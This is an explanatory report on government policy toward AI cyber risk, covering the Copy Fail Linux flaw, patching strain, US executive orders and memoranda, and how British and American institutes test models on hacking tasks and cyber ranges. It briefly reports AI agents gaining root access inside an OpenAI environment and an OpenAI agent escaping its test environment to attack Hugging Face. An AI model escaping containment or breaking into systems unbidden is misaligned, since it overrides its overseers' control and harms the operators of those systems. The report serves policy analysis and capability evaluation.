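# Government policy on AI cyber risk: testing models and sharing threat information

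## What cyber risk does AI add, and who is responsible for it?

Government policy on AI cyber risk consists of the tests, rules and information channels states use to respond to AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. It deals mostly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models for all kinds of work, and the models have turned out to be good at breaking into computers. The same skill helps defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Governments therefore test new models for this ability and pass warnings and fixes to the mostly private organisations that run power, water, banking and hospitals.

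*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, describes how AI's ability to find software flaws grew over several years. In 2024 an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite during a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A year later, researchers at Berkeley used the models of the time to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association that the large AI developers support and that has reason to present its members' products as unsurprising, but these dated discoveries support his account. Many officials began to pay attention only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually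 strong results in attacking software.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can abuse, an exploit is a working method of abusing it, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities receive a number in an international register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). One of them, CVE-2026-31431 or "Copy Fail", was a flaw in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs much of cloud computing. It passed through every stage in under seven weeks in spring 2026 and is well documented.

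An AI tool helped find a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel that let any ordinary user of a machine gain "root", the account that controls everything. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Linux Root Access Bug CVE-2026-31431 to KEV* (2026), the flaw arose from three changes to the code, in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each harmless on its own. Together they let a user overwrite four bytes of a program held in memory. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, had an idea about where such a flaw might be. According to Theori's disclosure page, *Copy Fail*, the company's AI tool then scanned the kernel's entire cryptographic code in about an hour, and this was the most serious flaw it found. The exploit was 732 bytes long.

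According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), Lee reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March, the developers put a fix into the main code on 1 April, the flaw received a CVE number on 22 April, and Theori published the flaw and its exploit on 29 April.

Most users get the kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat, not straight from its developers. The distribution has to adopt the fix and ship it, and the process faltered at this point. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, posted to a developers' mailing list, James (2026) complained that the kernel team had held a working exploit since the first report. Yet the severity rating the team issued on 25 April covered only forged data and crashes, not the possibility that a user could take over the machine. On 1 May, a kernel maintainer had told an earlier critic that the people who assign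 the ratings could not have known an attack was near, since nobody has to tell them when an exploit will come out. James disputed this, citing a public message of 27 March that had already mentioned the weak spot. Theori said it had since learned that distributions do not automatically receive such details.

Sources disagree on how many distributions had patches ready on 29 April. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reported that the major ones had issued patches before publication, as did Theori's page. On 30 April, Tenable listed Arch as patched, Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat as still patching, and Debian and Amazon Linux as vulnerable. Tenable's list is better evidence because it gives the status of each distribution, and it is consistent with James's complaint.

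On 1 May, two days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Hundreds of further exploits appeared within days. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck told CyberScoop that most looked like AI-made copies of the original with new banners and colours. An attacker needed some access to the machine first, which limited the damage.

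The slowest part, getting the fix onto machines, was still going on a week later. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice from a coordination centre that CISA sponsors, shows that the centre alerted 23 software suppliers on 6 May. Two days later, it still listed 18 of them as "unknown", meaning not confirmed as either affected or unaffected. Once a supplier releases a new kernel, administrators must install it and restart each machine. Their alternative is to switch off the faulty component, which may break programs that depend on it.

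### Which steps AI speeds up

AI has sped up finding and exploiting software flaws much more than fixing them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites reports that the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit has fallen from "months to hours", though the agency did not measure this itself. Models can also draft and test patches, but someone still has to confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and check that the repair does not break anything else. VulnCheck (2026) tracked 1,611 flaws found by AI and counted 27 released patches by 21 July.

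Organisations were slow to install patches before AI arrived. They fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, which draws on the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. Channel Insider's *Dataminr* (2026), which also draws on Verizon, reports that the median time to patch has risen from 32 to 43 days.

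Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined for VulnCheck the 495 flaws that first came under attack in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known attack had fallen to 80 days, from 120 in 2025. But the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication was about 200, as in the two years before. Attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. Garrity concluded that the effect of AI so far was "real but modest". However, evidence of attacks often surfaces late, and the count stops in June. The median also doesn't show that attackers were already using 23 percent of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication, too early for quick patching to help.

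*Patching in the AI age* (2026), in The Straits Times, cites a VulnCheck count of 100,000 flaws published in 2026 by mid-November, of which attackers had used 1,363. That share is the same as in Garrity's half-year figures, but the total is much larger. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" and to plan for the disruption that faster updates bring, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. It added that some old systems cannot take patches at all and need replacing. In November, outages hit banks, airlines and government offices in the United States. Security experts blamed patches that companies had rushed into core systems without full testing, and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that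 patching was at times causing short-term disruption. The Director of National Intelligence told Congress that nothing so far linked the outages to one another. Their causes remain unclear, but anyone who runs a core system risks an attack by patching late and an outage by patching too hastily.

CISA (2026) tried to ease that dilemma in June with a directive that lets federal agencies delay low-risk repairs but requires them to fix dangerous flaws quickly, within three days for the worst. In October, it gave them until Thursday of the same week to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). Such directives are mandatory only for federal agencies, though a bank or water company can choose to follow them.

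### Three kinds of risk

Copy Fail is an example of people using AI to look for flaws. In policy documents, "AI cyber risk" can also mean attacks on AI products, or AI agents that break into systems on their own initiative, and the documents often don't distinguish between the three.

The most familiar risk is people using AI in cyberattacks. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak or stolen passwords. AI helped the attacker reach more devices but did not provide a new technique, and a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, would have stopped much of the attack. States also use AI in attacks, and Meserole names groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea.

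AI systems are also attractive targets because companies give them access to confidential data and to other systems. In the first half of 2026, attackers broke into servers running LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, stole login details and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Garrity saw these attacks on VulnCheck's decoy machines. When he wrote, CISA's catalogue contained neither of the two LangFlow flaws. Of the 495 flaws in his count, 28 were in AI products.

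Some AI agents also enter systems nobody told them to enter. AI agents reportedly used a Linux flaw to gain root access inside an OpenAI environment, and CISA gave federal agencies until 30 August 2026 to fix the flaw, according to SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026).

A measure against one of these risks may do nothing about another. Restricting who can use a strong model hinders criminals, but it does not protect a badly secured LangFlow server or restrain an agent that the developer itself is running. In the last case, outsiders depend on the developer to notice what happened and tell someone.

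### Open and closed weights

How far a government can control access to a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers the model learns in training and needs to run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some of them, or withdraw it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reported that in spring 2026 developers kept their strongest models for attacking software away from the public while software makers used them to fix their products.

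Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker cannot take it back, which undermines the head start that a closed release gives defenders. Australia's signals intelligence agency warned, in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, that cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of Claude Mythos's discoveries, and that it is no longer safe to assume attackers will trail the frontier by many months. The warning suggests that the head start is short, though it does not show that these models are as capable as Mythos, because reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it. Meserole adds that a rival can shorten the head start further by training a "student" model on a stronger model's answers. This process, known as distillation, copies the stronger model's skill but not its safeguards. If the rival then releases the student openly, any attacker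 can use it.

Open weights also have legitimate uses in defence. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports the NCSC's warning that sending source code to an outside AI provider creates security risks. An organisation avoids those risks by running a model on its own machines. GAO's chief scientist said in ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* that this is also cheaper, but foreign developers build many of the available models, and US agencies can make only limited use of those.

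### Why this needs public policy

A company that sells software or runs a power station has its own reasons to keep intruders out. The case for government involvement starts from the fact that no single group has all the necessary knowledge. Private companies run most critical infrastructure and know their own equipment. AI developers know best what their models can do, often months before anyone else. Intelligence agencies know most about the attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) reports that US agencies have confirmed extensive Chinese intrusions into American critical infrastructure, which the agencies believe China would use for sabotage in a crisis. In the Copy Fail case, a vital detail failed to get from one group of Linux programmers to another even though they share a mailing list. A water utility doesn't have even that kind of channel to an AI developer or an intelligence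 agency unless someone sets one up.

Meserole points out that poorly defended operators in water, energy, health care and local government used to be hardly worth a skilled attacker's time. Automation makes them worth attacking. They are also the least able to pay for better defences, and the people who would lose their water in an attack on a small utility don't set its security budget.

Experts disagree about which side will gain more from AI. Withers argues that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to cover everything, and running the best models on everything may cost more than defenders can afford. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools, because they care less about collateral damage. Garrity and Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official who now works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, think wider access to strong models helps defenders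 more, because they can repair software before anyone attacks it. Their argument holds only if the repairs get installed, and the patching figures are not encouraging. Withers thinks the outcome is still open and that policy can shape it. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so it is hard for now to measure which side is gaining more.

### The responsible bodies

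In the United States, CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps federal agencies and private operators defend their networks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share threat information, is also abbreviated as CISA. Threat information is anything that helps defenders, such as signs of an attack or ways to block it. Here, "CISA" always means the agency, and "the 2015 sharing law" means the statute.

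The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows the attackers and their methods. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in autumn 2026, tests AI models, and several developers share information with it voluntarily. The US Treasury looks after the financial sector. When an outage at JPMorgan Chase spread to other banks on 16 November 2026, Treasury officials and a bank regulator phoned lenders within minutes to check that it was not an attack, according to a source in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026).

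The National Cyber Director, whose office Congress established in 2021, advises the president and coordinates strategy across all of these. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reports that Davies took over from Sean Cairncross in November 2026, after the outages. CISA's leadership was also unsettled. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that senators questioned the president's nominee to run the agency that same week about proposed cuts to its budget and staff.

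Britain divides the work more simply. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government, and the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on how to defend themselves.

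## What do American AI strategies say about cyber risk?

Presidents Biden and Trump issued five main documents on AI and cyber risk between October 2023 and June 2026. Only the first, an order by Biden, required AI developers in general to report on their most powerful models. Trump repealed it, and his four documents mostly assign tasks to federal agencies and invite companies to help.

### The 2023 order and its repeal

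Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the rules applied to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The dangers covered by the order included models that find and exploit software flaws automatically. The order did not give the government power to block a release.

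Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the research staff of the US Congress. Three days later he told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. His officials later wrote that the repealed order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Vice President Vance had argued that such rules protect established companies from newcomers.

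The repeal left the government dependent on what developers chose to share. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the results.

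### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, Trump's first broad AI strategy, on 23 July 2025. Most of its 28 pages deal with innovation, data centres and exports. Its cyber recommendations are for federal agencies and have no deadlines, though officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

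The White House wanted CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks. Because American companies lead in AI, officials expected adversaries to soon have the dangerous capabilities found in American models. The White House also wanted CAISI and the national security agencies to check rivals' models for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors, because American businesses might use those models in critical infrastructure. Backdoors are hidden ways for an outsider to take control.

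Other recommendations dealt with attacks on AI products. The Department of Homeland Security was to set up an AI information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies would exchange threat information. Existing ISACs each serve one sector, such as banking, but this one would serve every sector that uses AI. The department was also to publish guidance for companies on flaws specific to AI systems, and federal agencies were to share information about the flaws they knew of. The guidance has to cover problems that ordinary patching may not solve. For instance, an attacker who adds false examples to a model's training data can corrupt the model without touching its code.

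The recommendations on secure design mainly covered the government's own systems. The Pentagon was to improve its frameworks for responsible and generative AI. The Director of National Intelligence was to publish a standard for AI assurance, meaning the evidence that a system is reliable and secure enough to use. For incident response, the White House asked NIST to work with industry to add AI to response teams' standards and equipment. CISA was to revise its playbooks, the step-by-step instructions agencies follow after an attack, so that security chiefs would consult the officials in charge of AI.

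*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, assessed all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found seven complete, 54 partly carried out and nine in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public information. The audit's published account gives no status for the AI ISAC, the guidance on flaws, the playbooks or the intelligence standard. In related work, federal security chiefs announced a working group in October 2026 on how to govern AI security, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*.

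| Recommendation of July 2025 | Who leads | What had become of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models | CAISI, with developers | Under way, but a June 2026 order gave the NSA a leading part in classified cyber tests (Congressional Research Service) |
| Evaluate rivals' models | CAISI, with national security agencies | Reports published on the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary one with Britain's AISI on Kimi K3's cyber abilities (Wilson Center) |
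| ISAC for AI | Department of Homeland Security | Draft memo under review in February 2026, with no launch date (Cybersecurity Dive) |
| Guidance on flaws in AI systems | Department of Homeland Security | Unclear |
| Secure design | Pentagon and Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence standard unclear; the National Cyber Director's office was working on a separate AI security framework (ExecutiveGov) |
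| Incident response | NIST for standards, CISA for playbooks | Playbooks unclear; security chiefs were preparing a general government-wide exercise in October 2026 (MeriTalk) |

The testing of rivals' models has the clearest results, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use those results when they buy software or protect infrastructure. It also found that progress was generally easiest to show where a department could comply by issuing a document. It is therefore more surprising that the status of the guidance on AI flaws is missing, since guidance is a document and private operators need to be able to find it.

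Supporters of America's AI Action Plan liked its reliance on private companies. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Amazon, which sells AI services, as looking forward to further collaboration. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, from the free-market think tank R Street, calls the plan a roadmap for innovation led by the private sector. Tews (2025), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, welcomes the plan's proposal to use AI to defend pipelines, power grids and banks, and notes that the plan also treats badly secured AI as a risk.

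Most of the doubts were about staffing. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2025 that NIST was losing AI and cyber researchers, which had already hampered CAISI, and that layoffs at CISA could make it harder to run something like an AI ISAC. The ISAC was still delayed seven months later, so the concern was reasonable, although the official in charge said the delay came from wanting to get the relationship with industry right.

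### The National Cyber Strategy of March 2026

The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* on 6 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) describes it as a seven-page document with six priorities: changing adversaries' behaviour, simplifying regulation, modernising federal networks, securing critical infrastructure, promoting new technology, and training more cyber workers.

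AI comes up mainly in two of these. The administration wants federal networks to adopt AI security tools faster. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the administration promises to secure everything AI depends on, from data centres to models, and to use AI agents that detect and disrupt foreign threats on their own. It also intends to counter foreign AI platforms that censor or spy on their users.

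The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that all six of the strategy's priorities resemble earlier policy. The role of private companies changes more. In its strategy, the Biden administration asked companies to work with the government against attackers and to build safer products, whereas Trump's strategy suggests that they might act against attackers' networks themselves. Congress has debated this idea, known as "hack-back", for years without settling who would approve the targets, what tools companies could use, or who would be liable for mistakes. AI agents that act on their own would make those questions more urgent.

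*White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America*, by the market research firm Forrester, criticised the strategy for giving little guidance on how to carry it out. The National Cyber Director had promised an action plan, but the White House did not release one with the strategy. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for university technology staff, said its readers had no new regulatory duties. It added that the administration had yet to explain in detail how CISA would do its share with its limited capacity.

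### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the order's opening section, he credits American success in AI partly to light regulation but accepts that advanced AI creates new national security problems. The order has three main parts.

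The first is about defence. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise protecting military, intelligence and civilian government systems. CISA was to help states, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including strong AI models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

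The second part of the order is about new models, and gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of cyber ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary procedure for developers to give the government early access to such models. Trump ruled out using this part to create a compulsory licence for AI models. In the third part, he told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

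Although Biden's order was repealed, the Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks are similar to those in Trump's. Biden's order required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but the government received only the results of developers' own tests. Trump's order makes participation voluntary, but developers who take part give officials access to the model itself. Its threshold also depends on what a model can do, which is a better indicator of danger than the computing power used to train it. The weakness, as the Congressional Research Service points out, is that a major developer can decline to take part.

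Responsibility also shifted within the government. The Action Plan had put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models, but the order does not mention it. The director of the NSA sets the threshold, and the Commerce Department is one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

The order came with no new money. It is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies can spend only what Congress has already given them. The White House budget office was to check whether existing grants could support tools that use AI to find flaws. The Congressional Research Service says the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funds in its 2027 budget. The lack of new money matters most for the small hospitals and utilities that the order names.

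Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects responses from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The think tank broadly welcomed the order, which takes up several of its recommendations. Researcher Jam Kraprayoon warned that a powerful model alone would not make a hospital safer, because somebody also has to build tools that suit the hospital's work, test them and help staff use them. Theo Bearman objected that the order's threshold covers only cyber abilities and leaves out others, such as helping with biological weapons. He also wanted qualified outside testers, in case government staff cannot keep up with the number of new models.

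*New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, warns that the voluntary review might become a "standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect of a responsible company. A developer that skipped the review could then find it harder to defend itself in court after an attack.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four principles: adopt AI quickly, adapt commercial products, make sure they are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders accountable for lawful use. It replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum 25.

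Several of its tasks directly concern cyber risk, and all were due within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies were to write standard methods for testing AI systems and a set of basic security practices. They were also to help "willing" companies protect their most advanced technology, including against distillation by rivals. That help could include threat information, joint red-team exercises, staff vetting and better protection for data centres.

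Companies that sell AI to these agencies face stricter terms. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can, without the government's approval, switch off, weaken or significantly change a system the military relies on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. These terms limit a developer's power to withdraw a closed model when the military is the customer.

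Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift in priority from careful governance to rapid adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was more critical, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy.

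### From AI safety to AI security

The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in these documents from AI safety to AI security. It uses "safety" for goals such as making models act in line with human values, a concern of Biden's order, and "security" for goals such as protecting AI systems from cyberattacks and other outside threats.

Biden's and Trump's AI policies differ in overall emphasis, but they overlap. Biden's order already dealt with models that could attack computers. Trump's Action Plan recommended research into why models behave as they do and how to control them. Memorandum 11 requires military AI to be "steerable" and "controllable".

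The distinction works worst for AI agents that break into systems without being told to. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. This was both a security breach and a failure to control a model. Order 14409 directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into systems, which does not clearly cover an agent that nobody told to attack. In June, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had pointed out another gap. He wanted the government's tests to include models that developers use internally, because developers often run their strongest models this way long before they release them, if they release them at all.

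The government's dealings with AI developers remained mostly voluntary. In March, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, observed that Trump's approach relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the 2015 information-sharing law makes possible (CNAS, 2026). On 1 October, the National Cyber Director was still warning against overregulation and calling for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

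Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* described the government as having moved from Trump's early hands-off approach to actively monitoring what AI can do. By July 2026, after the White House had intervened in individual releases, many AI companies were asking for more consistent regulation, according to Gold. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security now looked far-sighted, but that the White House had departed from the plan in practice and left the market uncertain.

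On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to work out the federal government's role in AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it and that it has 120 days to make recommendations. Its name follows a 29 September order telling agencies to call AI "super intelligence". In November its members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. The Action Plan and Order 14409 had both given CISA work to do, but the agency was absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

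## How do governments measure a model's ability to attack computers?

Britain's AISI and the American CAISI both publish tests of how well AI models can attack computers. In most of these tests, the testers give a model a goal, hacking tools and a scaffold, which is a program that lets the model run commands and read the results. The model then works alone until it reaches the goal, stops trying or uses up its budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

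AISI has had to make its tests harder. It began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved on to short hacking tasks and later to whole simulated networks, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

### Short tasks

The simplest hands-on test is "capture the flag", a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The tester hides a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, behind a weakness in a small computer system, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read the flag. Marking is automatic because the flag is either right or wrong. The score is the share of attempts that succeed.

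AISI has 96 of these tasks, covering skills such as breaking into websites, defeating weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by AISI, describes a subset of 70 that the institute uses to compare models over time. Of these 70, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

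In late 2023, the best models solved fewer than 9 percent of the tasks at the one-to-three-year level. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they solved half. No model had solved any of the hardest tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them in 73 percent of its attempts.

A high score shows that a model has particular skills, but not that it can combine them in a long attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a test specifies exactly what to look for, whereas a real attacker has to work that out. A model may also have been trained on published solutions. This is a particular concern with public collections such as CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult challenges that CAISI took from a teaching platform at Arizona State University.

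### Exploit-development tasks

Other tests begin with a known flaw and measure how much damage a model can do with it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

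The benchmark awards up to 16 marks per flaw. A model earns the easier marks for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the harder ones for reading and changing memory at will and running its own code. CAISI reports the share of all available marks that each model earns. In July 2026, Mythos Preview earned 57 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38 percent. CAISI and AISI used the same benchmark that month in their joint test of a Chinese model, and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

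The partial marks are useful because they separate causing a crash, which is usually a nuisance, from running one's own code, which can mean taking over the machine. But a high score shows only that a model can exploit a flaw somebody else found, as attackers do when they study a new patch to break into machines that don't have it yet. All 41 flaws are also in one piece of software.

### Cyber ranges

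A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it can steal data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps are grouped into nine milestones.

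Testers record how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

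A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. The change between versions of Mythos Preview matters for governments that test models before release, because a developer may keep improving a model after handing over a copy.

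Step counts are hard to interpret when a model fails. As AISI points out, a model that stops at step 11 may lack the skill for that step or be unable to keep track of such a long plan.

The Last Ones was also an easy target, with planted flaws and weak defences. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate office, management and research systems. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. The model starts without a password and has to find its own way to take control of the research systems, because AISI didn't plant a route.

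On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

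The way the models got in may matter more than their speed. They formed theories about the network, designed experiments to test those theories and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI plans to test other companies' models too.

### Studies of help for human attackers

All the results so far come from models working alone. An uplift study instead measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers typically divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same security tasks. One group can use the AI model, while the other has only existing tools such as a search engine. The score is the difference between the groups, for instance in how many people succeed or how long they take.

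Tests of models working alone cannot measure how much a model helps a human attacker. A model that fails on a cyber range might still help a person complete the one step that had been too hard for them. AISI includes uplift studies among its methods, but it did not measure how much the two Astra models would help a human attacker in Zero Energy.

Uplift studies also have weaknesses. Their results depend on whom the researchers recruit, because a model that helps beginners a lot may do little for experts. Volunteers may also be less determined than criminals. Because people have to do the tasks, a study is harder to repeat for every new model than an automatic test.

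### Time horizons

The percentage of test tasks a model completes is hard to relate to anything outside the test. AISI therefore also reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI uses a method developed by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

AISI first establishes how long each task takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Then it runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve that relates success to task length. In its basic form, the curve is:

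p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *p(t)* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80 percent success is the task length at which *p(t)* equals 0.8, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/k). If *k* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50 percent has a one-hour horizon at 80 percent, so a horizon means little without its success rate. AISI estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

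AISI then follows the horizon of the best models from one release to the next and calculates how long it takes to double. In November 2025, it estimated eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months. The difference is large because growth compounds. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows in a year by a factor of 2^(12/d):

- With a doubling time of 8 months, one hour becomes 2^1.5, or about 2.8 hours, after a year and 8 hours after two years.
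- With a doubling time of 4.7 months, one hour becomes 2^2.55, or about 5.9 hours, after a year and about 34 hours after two.

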